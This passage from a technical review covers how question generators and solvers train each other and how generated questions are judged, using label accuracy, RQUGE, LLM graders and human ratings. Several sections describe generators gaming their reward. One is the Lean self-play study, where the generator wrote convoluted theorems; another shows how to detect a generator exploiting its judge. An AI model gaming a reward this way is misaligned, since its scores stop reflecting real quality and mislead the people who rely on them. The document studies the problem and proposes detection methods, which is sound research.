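The reward peaks in the middle because of how the solver learns. Reinforcement learning compares the solver's attempts at one problem and makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. The attempts differ most when half succeed, since the variance $p(1-p)$ is then at its maximum of 0.25. Huang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that the distance between the solver's current behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at least

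$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

where $\beta$ is a training setting that controls how varied the solver's answers remain. This guarantees the most room for improvement at $p = 0.5$. But it is only a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out that the solver could learn just as much from a harder problem.

In the theory, $p$ is the share of correct answers, but R-Zero can only measure how often the solver agrees with itself. An ambiguous problem earns the full reward if the solver gives two different answers five times each. A clear problem also earns it if the solver gives the same wrong answer half the time.

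Other systems give the highest reward at a different success rate. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the generator a reward of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. One success in eight attempts gives 0.875 and four give 0.5, so the reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely gets right. Liu and colleagues compared these rewards in their own system, SPICE, using a model with 4 billion parameters. Average benchmark scores were 40.7 with the Absolute Zero reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with SPICE's. The last two rewards both peak at a 50% success rate, so the results favour a peak in the middle, at least for that model.

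### Do the labels get worse as the problems get harder?

In R-Zero they did. Huang and colleagues took 200 problems from each of the first three training rounds. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the third, which shows that the problems had become harder. They also checked the labels against answers from stronger models:

| Training round | Correct labels according to GPT-4o | Correct labels according to Gemini |
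|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | – | 42% |

Both columns show a steep fall, although they come from different samples and neither GPT-4o nor Gemini is always right. *VisPlay* (2025), which trains models on questions about images, reports a similar decline in the estimated accuracy of the labels, from 72% to 61%, as the questions became harder.

Wrong labels can also reinforce themselves. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that once a wrong answer wins the vote, training rewards the solver for giving it. The wrong answer then becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin.

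R-Zero's solver improved for three rounds, reaching an average of 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks, but dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause, but probably not the only one. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that models also lose variety when they train only on their own output.

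Results were worse when they used a single model as both generator and solver. Label accuracy was lower in every round, and performance peaked after the first. This fits the earlier evidence that a model is poor at checking its own questions.

#### Getting the answer from somewhere else

The most direct remedy is to stop using the solver's vote as the label. Absolute Zero had already done this for programming problems. In one type of problem, the generator writes a program and an input, a computer runs the program, and the solver predicts the output. The computed output is the correct label, so one model can be both generator and solver without confirming its own mistakes.

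*Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to video. A program produces a short animation along with a record of every event in it, and the correct answers come from that record. The most common answer, which voting would have chosen, was wrong in 52.5% of 7,420 sets of eight answers. In 14.8% of the sets, all eight answers agreed on the same wrong option. R-Zero would exclude such unanimous mistakes because it keeps only problems on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, but a filter that trusted unanimous answers would keep them.

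No program can compute the answers to questions about ordinary text, so SPICE takes them from documents. Liu and colleagues report an average score of 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. The generator can still misread a document, but the labels don't depend on the solver's answers.

Another option is to break a hard problem into parts that the solver can already handle and combine the answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in tests with Bash, a language for computer commands, 90.6% of labels made this way were correct in the first round and 80.6% in the third. When the solver answered the whole problem at once, accuracy fell from 7.9% to 0.5%. Breaking problems into parts only works when they divide neatly, and many reading questions don't.

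#### Correct labels and useless questions

A generator can exploit the reward even when the labels are perfect. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models on theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof, so the solver couldn't earn a reward for a wrong proof. The generator was meant to write easier theorems that would help the solver with a fixed set of hard ones.

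When the reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the generator increasingly produced long, convoluted theorems. Over 80% of them ended in a series of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver proved many more generated theorems than in the comparison run described below, but made less progress on the hard ones.

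To stop this drift, a third model graded each generated theorem for clarity and relevance to the hard problem. The generator's reward was its success-rate score multiplied by this grade, so a messy theorem earned little even if its difficulty was right. The drift stopped, and the solver was ahead throughout training. It was projected to eventually solve 67.1% of the hard problems, compared with 65.5% without the grader. That gap is small because the projections could vary by about a point, but the grader had a large effect on the theorems themselves. The grader also depended heavily on human inspection. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the generated theorems, and adjusted the grading instructions each time they found a new flaw.

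### Signs that a generator is exploiting the judge

A narrowing range of questions is the easiest sign to detect. In Xie and colleagues' study, "what year" questions grew to almost half of the output. The evaluator can track opening words, average length and repeated phrases throughout training with very little computation. Comparing these measurements with those for human-written questions about the same texts helps, because questions on some topics are naturally similar.

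R-Zero penalizes similar questions to keep the generator's questions varied. It groups the questions in each batch by BLEU and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. Without the penalty, the solver's average score in mathematics fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But BLEU only detects shared wording, so the generator could avoid the penalty by asking the same kind of question in different words.

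Variety alone doesn't prove that questions are good. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PQR*, studied the reverse case, in which a program searches for questions that a shopping assistant answers badly, and compared the results with real shoppers' questions. One search method, PAIR, produced slightly more varied questions than the shoppers did, but people rated them 1.51 out of 3 for realism, compared with 2.69 for the real ones. Questions from another method, GEPA, scored 2.24 for realism but were much less varied. Measuring only variety or only realism would have missed a problem with one of the methods.

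Scores that rise while human ratings stay flat or fall are stronger evidence, as in Hosking and Riedel's experiment. The evaluator can set aside a fixed group of passages, save the questions the generator writes about them at several points in training, and have people rate the questions in random order without knowing which version wrote each one. If people check 200 questions from each of two versions and find about two thirds sound, a difference of less than about 9 percentage points could easily be chance. A few hundred ratings can therefore reveal a large drop in quality but not a slow decline.

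A judge that plays no part in training is easier to run often. If, for example, the pass rate rises from 62% to 85% with the training judge but stays at 60% with the other judge, the generator has probably learned something specific to the training judge. Hosking and Riedel saw a similar warning sign when they trained the generator only on QANet's answers. Their language model's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, rose by 226.

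The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two judges may share a weakness, or the new questions may be sound but too hard for the second judge. The check also works only if the second judge isn't used for other decisions. If an evaluator saves 50 versions of the generator and keeps the one with the highest pass rate from the second judge, they are selecting for that judge's mistakes too. They then need a third judge or new human ratings to find out how good the chosen version is.

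## How the score compares with human and stronger-model grading

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. The result depends on what the raters rated, how closely they agreed and how many bad questions they saw, so the same judge can do well in one study and badly in another. Researchers can also use human ratings to compare judges with graders, which rate a question directly instead of answering it.

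### How closely people agree

Three postgraduate students in computer science rated the 3,000 QGEval questions on seven qualities: fluency, clarity, conciseness, relevance, consistency with the passage, answerability and answer consistency. Fu and colleagues measured the students' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

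In the first round, alpha was only 0.354 for answerability and 0.559 for answer consistency. The annotators then reviewed suspicious ratings, such as those where one annotator differed from the other two by two points, and discussed questions that had received a 1, a 2 and a 3. This raised alpha to 0.661 and 0.800. Two education experts checked 100 of the questions and judged over 96% of the ratings for each quality accurate.

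These figures limit how well any metric can do. Even a metric that measured answerability perfectly would not have a correlation of 1 with the ratings, because the ratings contain mistakes. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one annotator, which is only roughly right, the highest correlation that a metric can expect with the average of $k$ annotators is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}}$$

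With three annotators, this gives a limit of 0.79 based on the first-round agreement on answerability and 0.92 based on the second. The second figure is probably too high, since the annotators agreed partly because they had talked to each other. But even 0.79 is far above the correlations most metrics reach, so noise in the ratings can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

### Why RQUGE gets 0.60 in one study and 0.21 in another

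Mohammadshahi and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.604 between RQUGE and human ratings of answerability, but the correlation on QGEval was 0.211. Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the gap.

One difference is how the studies define answerability. Mohammadshahi and colleagues told their annotators to give the top mark only if the question contained all the important information and was consistent with the target answer. QGEval rates the match with the target answer separately, as answer consistency, and RQUGE's correlation with that rating was 0.561, close to its result in the original study.

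In QGEval, a question can be answerable even if its answer doesn't match the target. One passage mentions a company of 40 men who began building a fort in 1754, and the target answer is "40". The generated question is "How many men did Duquesne send to relieve Saint-Pierre?" According to the passage, that French force had 500 men. The annotators gave the question 3 out of 3 for answerability and 1 for answer consistency. A capable judge will answer "500", and RQUGE should then give the question a low score. That score would correctly reflect the mismatch with the target, but it would lower RQUGE's correlation with answerability.

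The other difference is the share of bad questions. In QGEval, most ratings are 3, and answerability averages 2.79. Mohammadshahi and colleagues deliberately chose two generators of very different quality, so their raters probably saw more variation. This share can change the correlation even if the judge's ability stays the same. Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound questions and 30% of faulty ones. If half the questions are sound, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.61 with the truth. The correlation falls to 0.39 if 95% are sound, and to 0.19 if 99% are.

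RQUGE's correlation was also lower on MS MARCO than on the other two datasets, which the overall 0.604 doesn't show. On MS MARCO it was 0.400, no better than the 0.401 of another metric, CTC. CTC checks how well the question's words align with the passage and the target, without answering the question.

RQUGE's lead on SQuAD also depends on the type of correlation. Its Pearson correlation was 0.69, against 0.39 for BARTScore, which compares the generated question with a reference. But their Spearman correlations were almost equal, at 0.39 and 0.38. Pearson correlation gives more weight to extreme scores, so RQUGE's advantage probably comes from a few very bad questions that it scored very low. Similarly, on QGEval, RQUGE gave high scores to questions that people rated 3 for answer consistency, but it couldn't reliably separate the 2s from the 1s.

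### Comparing generators with the score

A judge that can't rank individual questions well might still rank generators, because errors partly cancel out over 200 questions from each. Fu and colleagues published the average scores for the 14 generators and the human references. Here are seven of these 15 sources:

| Who wrote the questions | Answer consistency, rated by people (1–3) | RQUGE (1–5) |
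|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with examples | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| People | 2.77 | 4.14 |
| BART-large | 2.74 | 4.36 |
| T5-large | 2.72 | 4.35 |
| BART-base | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 2.34 | 3.56 |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 2.16 | 3.39 |

Across all 15 question sources, average RQUGE scores and average annotator ratings have a correlation of 0.94, but almost all of it comes from four weak sources at the bottom of both lists. Among the other 11, the correlation is −0.11. The human-written questions ranked 11th out of 15 by RQUGE score but second by annotator rating.

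Some of the disorder among the top 11 is noise, because their human averages are all between 2.59 and 2.77. The judge's limits probably contribute too. Half of the passages came from HotpotQA, and Nguyen and colleagues had already found that RQUGE gives lower scores to questions that require both passages. BART and T5 are small models trained on the same datasets, and their questions may be easier for RQUGE's judge to answer.

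An evaluator can therefore use RQUGE to identify a generator that often misses its target, but not to pick the best of several good ones. This limit matters more now than it did in 2022, since most current generators would count as good.

### Answering the question or grading it

In 2024, Fu and colleagues also had language models grade the answerability of 450 of the QGEval questions. RQUGE had a correlation of 0.250 with the human ratings on this subset. GPT-4 reached 0.296 when it simply gave a rating and 0.356 with G-Eval, which makes the model reason step by step before rating. GPT-3.5 did worse than RQUGE both ways, at 0.195 and 0.228. With 450 questions, each correlation has a standard error of at least 0.04, so the gap between RQUGE and GPT-4's simple rating could easily be due to chance.

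The same group tested newer graders in *ErrEval* in January 2026. Fu and colleagues asked each model to reason before rating, and they used all of QGEval. These are the correlations with human ratings:

| Method | Answerability | Answer consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQUGE | 0.211 | 0.561 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.208 | 0.119 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.372 | 0.375 | 0.334 |
| GPT-4o | 0.325 | 0.512 | 0.342 |
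| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.398 | 0.432 | 0.422 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku with error labels | 0.460 | 0.533 | 0.428 |

The best graders are far ahead of RQUGE on answerability and fluency. RQUGE still ranks first on answer consistency, even though its judge dates from 2022 and is much smaller than any of these graders. Having a model answer the question seems to be a good way to check whether it matches the target answer, and a stronger judge would probably do better still, though neither study tested one. The graders are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which could probably grade better than the table shows.

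The best method also depends on the dataset. On SimQG, a set of 500 questions from three generators, RQUGE's correlation with answerability was 0.345, while the four graders' correlations ranged from 0.537 to 0.677. Training models specifically to grade text didn't help much on QGEval, where two such models, JudgeLM and Prometheus 2, had correlations with answerability of 0.218 and 0.156.

The "error labels" in the last row are the main idea of *ErrEval*. A small model first checks the question for ten kinds of error, and the grader then receives the labels relevant to the quality it is rating. On a sample of QGEval questions, these labels raised Llama 3's average correlation across the seven qualities from 0.293 to 0.462. Human labels raised it to 0.504, so the small model's labels produced about 80% of the improvement that human labels did.

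The improvement may be smaller on benchmarks other than QGEval. Part of the small model's training data came from BART, T5 and Flan-T5 generators working on SQuAD and HotpotQA, and the same kinds of generator produced most of the QGEval questions. The labels raised the graders' average correlations by a relative 4.5% on SimQG, compared with 13.2% on QGEval.

#### Graders are too lenient

The correlations don't show which kind of mistake graders make. Fu and colleagues counted how often Llama 3 gave the top mark to a question that people had rated 2 or lower. It did this for 83.7% of the questions with poor answerability and 93.5% of those with poor answer consistency. With error labels, these rates fell to 71.7% and 81.3%, still far too high for filtering.

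GPT-4 was much better in the PMAN experiments, but it leaned the same way. *Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* reports its verdicts on 200 questions from real generators, which the researchers had labelled themselves:

| Type of question | Sound questions accepted | Faulty questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | 57 of 59 (97%) | 10 of 41 (24%) |
| Other answer | 47 of 48 (98%) | 11 of 52 (21%) |

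GPT-4 almost never rejected a sound question, but it accepted more than a fifth of the faulty ones. PMAN ranked four generators in the same order as people did. It gave them 42%, 41%, 76% and 97%, and people gave them 40%, 33%, 69% and 97%. The two scores were equal for the strongest generator, and PMAN's were higher for the other three, by 2, 8 and 7 points.

Graders tend to overrate hard questions. They don't have to answer them, so they may give a good rating to one just because it looks reasonable.

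### What graders do with nonsense

The 2025 shared task described in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) tested this leniency by giving graders obviously wrong material. In the task, "teacher" systems wrote questions about a text, "student" systems answered them using only the text, and "evaluator" systems rated the answers from 0 to 100. The texts included school textbooks, a lecture and fact-checks of Czech politicians.

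The organisers damaged some of the answers by shuffling their words, or replaced the text with one of a different kind. A good grader should rate nearly all of these close to 0. The average ratings were:

| Grader | Original material | Shuffled answer or wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 13 |

In another test the answers belonged to a different question, and in a third the questions were scrambled, random or about other material. The paper's text and captions disagree about which results belong to which test, but the ratings stayed far too high in both, at 59 and 67 for Gemma, 58 and 59 for Mistral, and 26 and 49 for GPT-4.1-nano.

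Some of the high ratings may be fair, since a student system deserved a good mark if it replied that a nonsensical question had no answer in the text. Others are clear mistakes. In one case, the text was about the election committee of the Czech Pirate Party, and the question was how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin. A student system explained the process from memory, and Gemma gave the answer 95 out of 100, although nothing in the text supported it.

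These graders rated answers, but a grader of generated questions has much the same job. Both receive a text, a question and an answer, but for generated questions the answer is the target. If the grader accepts any answer that sounds related to the topic, it will accept many questions that miss their target.

Only two teams entered valid graders, and all three models in the table are small, so the results are weak evidence about leading models. The test is easy to repeat with any grader. Šindelář and Bojar noticed that models asked for a rating from 0 to 100 often used only the two ends of the scale. They suggest using a short scale with a description of each level, or asking the grader to compare several items, but they haven't tested either.

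#### Rating whole sets of questions

The organisers also had to decide which teacher system wrote the best questions. They compared one set from human experts, one from GPT-4.1-nano and two from the competing teams. They computed their automatic scores from embeddings, without having a model answer the questions. The scores measured how relevant the questions were to the text, how evenly they covered it and how much they differed from one another.

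They then had GPT-4.1-mini rank three sets at a time on four criteria, such as coverage and usefulness for learning. Finally, they revised these rankings by hand for one document of each kind. The ranges in the table cover the four criteria:

| Who wrote the questions | Automatic rank (best is 4) | GPT-4.1-mini's rank (best is 3) | Revised by hand (best is 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.47 | 2.48–2.83 | 2.36–2.58 |
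| DeepSeek and Llama | 2.50 | 1.72–1.86 | 2.25–2.40 |
| Human experts | 2.48 | 2.08–2.19 | 1.62–2.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.48 | 1.36–1.83 | 1.40–1.50 |

The automatic scores gave each set an average rank of almost exactly 2.5, which is what random ranking would produce. Yet many of Mistral's questions were about a completely different part of the material, and both GPT-4.1-mini and the organisers ranked Mistral last on most or all of the criteria.

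The organisers made the hand-revised ranks by starting from the model's rankings and changing about half of them, mostly by one place, so the revised ranks aren't an independent check. Comparing graders is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the four sets in the same overall order as GPT-4.1-mini, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano ranked Mistral slightly above the DeepSeek and Llama system. It seems to have been too weak to detect the misplaced questions, just as a weak judge can fail to find an answer.

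### Does a grader need to know the answer?

In principle, a grader has to solve the question too. To decide whether 488 is the sum of the first eight prime numbers, it has to add them up or trust the target. So we would expect graders to make more mistakes on questions they can't answer.

The PMAN experiments offer some indirect evidence because they tested the prompt with and without the instruction to answer first. The test used 100 yes/no questions, half of them sound. When GPT-3.5 gave only a verdict, it accepted one of the 50 sound questions and none of the 50 faulty ones. When it answered first, it accepted 38 sound questions but also 23 faulty ones, so its accuracy rose only from 51% to 65%. GPT-4 was right 91% of the time when it answered first and 93% when it didn't. Answering first made a large difference to the weaker model, but its answers were often not reliable enough to base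 a verdict on.

*ErrEval* includes a simpler test of whether models can tell if questions from SQuAD 2.0 are answerable. Llama 3 8B was right 62.9% of the time, Qwen3 8B 74.4%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 78.5% and GPT-4o 84.9%. This fits the idea that better readers are better graders. However, neither experiment separates the questions a grader can answer from those it can't, so they don't directly measure how being able to answer a question affects grading.

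An evaluator can use an audit set to measure how the grader's ability to answer questions affects its ratings. The grader first answers each question without seeing the target answer, and people mark its answers. The evaluator then compares the grader's rating errors on the questions it answered correctly with its rating errors on the rest. If the grader accepts 10% of the faulty questions in the first group and 50% in the second, its ratings of hard questions are very unreliable.

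Giving the grader a reference answer should help if the reference is correct. A model marking students' work then only has to compare two answers, which is much easier than solving the problem. But in question generation, the grader also has to check the target answer. If the prompt presents the target as a reference, the grader may accept it without checking. Llama 3 gave top marks to 93.5% of poor questions, which suggests that this is a real danger.

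A real reference would be a person's own answer to the generated question. If a person had answered "77" to the question about prime numbers, even a weak model could detect that 488 doesn't match. But once people have answered every question, the grader has little left to do. A substitute that takes less human work is an answer from a strong judge that is given the text but not the target. The judge's mistakes then carry over into the grading, but its answer doesn't depend on the target.

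### Qualities that need a grader or a person

Deroy, Maity and Sarkar (2024), in *MIRROR*, tested whether models can grade qualities that a judge's answers don't measure, such as novelty and grammar. GPT-3.5 wrote questions about school and science texts, and three educators and several models rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for GPT-4, the best of the graders, on the school texts:

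| Quality | Agreement among educators (kappa) | GPT-4's correlation with educators | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Appropriateness | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Complexity | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Novelty | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the feedback method, one model rates the question and lists its strengths and flaws. A second model receives the list and rates the question again, and the two continue until their ratings are identical twice in a row. This takes at least five model calls per question instead of one.

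The feedback improved every correlation, but it didn't make every rating more accurate. The educators gave the questions an average of 3.10 for complexity. GPT-4 gave them 3.92 on its own and 4.05 after feedback, so it moved further from the educators. The same happened with novelty. Two models can also agree on a wrong rating, and stopping when they agree doesn't prevent this.

Even expert ratings don't show how a question will work with pupils. In *From Model to Classroom*, Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2025) generated multiple-choice questions about Portuguese stories for elementary schools. Experts reviewed the questions, and then pupils answered them. Overall, the generated questions were similar in quality to human-written ones, and both had some problems with clarity and answerability. But the human-written questions were slightly harder and better at separating stronger pupils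 from weaker ones, and their wrong options were more tempting.

A question-answering model can't easily replace pupils in a trial of generated questions. Leite and colleagues doubt that such models make the same mistakes as students. Säuberli and Clematide found that GPT-4's agreement with people was within the human range, but their readers were adults and the sample was small.

### What each method costs

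The amount of computation a judge needs depends mostly on its size and the length of the text. RQUGE's judge has fewer than a billion parameters, while stronger-model graders are usually larger and need a separate prompt for each quality they grade.

For the QGEval study, Fu and colleagues paid about $6 at 2024 prices for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 800 questions, or less than a cent each. Rating all 3,000 questions on seven qualities would have taken 21,000 calls, which would have cost about $160 at that rate and more using GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. Because of their budget, they tested graders on only 450 questions and one quality. The three human annotators gave 63,000 ratings in the first round alone.

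Using a judge and a grader together can reduce the human work, because they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 questions are sound. The judge passes 80% of the sound questions and 20% of the faulty ones, and the grader accepts 98% and 21%, like GPT-4 in the PMAN experiment. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Result | Questions | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|
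| Both accept | 561 | 98% |
| They disagree | 246 | 60% |
| Both reject | 192 | 1% |

People could then focus on the 246 disagreements. Both models will miss some of the same faults, so the first group will contain more faulty questions than estimated. Even at 2%, a 40-question exam would have about one faulty question on average. That rate may be acceptable for training data, but for an exam, people need to check the first group as well.

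### Choosing a judge, a grader or people

In the table below, costs are relative to one run of a small judge on a short text, and "people" means subject experts if the text is specialised. Human labels from a random audit set can also correct the overall score.

| Situation | What to use | Relative cost | What people should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the target; easy questions, short text, low stakes | A judge that doesn't see the target | Lowest | A small random sample |
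| Match with the target; hard questions | The strongest affordable judge, with several attempts | Higher with each attempt | A sample of failures, and some passes |
| Match with the target; long text | A judge that handles long texts well, run on both the full text and the evidence passage | Rises with length; two runs per question | Questions that fail only with the full text |
| Answerability and clarity | A strong grader, plus a judge that can reply "unanswerable" | One large-model call per quality, plus the judge | Disagreements, and a sample of questions that both accept |
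| Grammar and conciseness | A grader | One large-model call per quality | A small random sample |
| Novelty, complexity and teaching value | People, with a grader only for rough sorting | High | Every question that will be used, or a large sample |
| Rejecting a poor generator | A judge | Low | A small sample, to confirm the cause |
| Ranking several good generators | People, with a judge to make the estimate more precise | High | A new random sample from each generator |
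| Questions for an important exam | A judge and a grader for filtering, then experts, then a trial with students | Highest | Every question |
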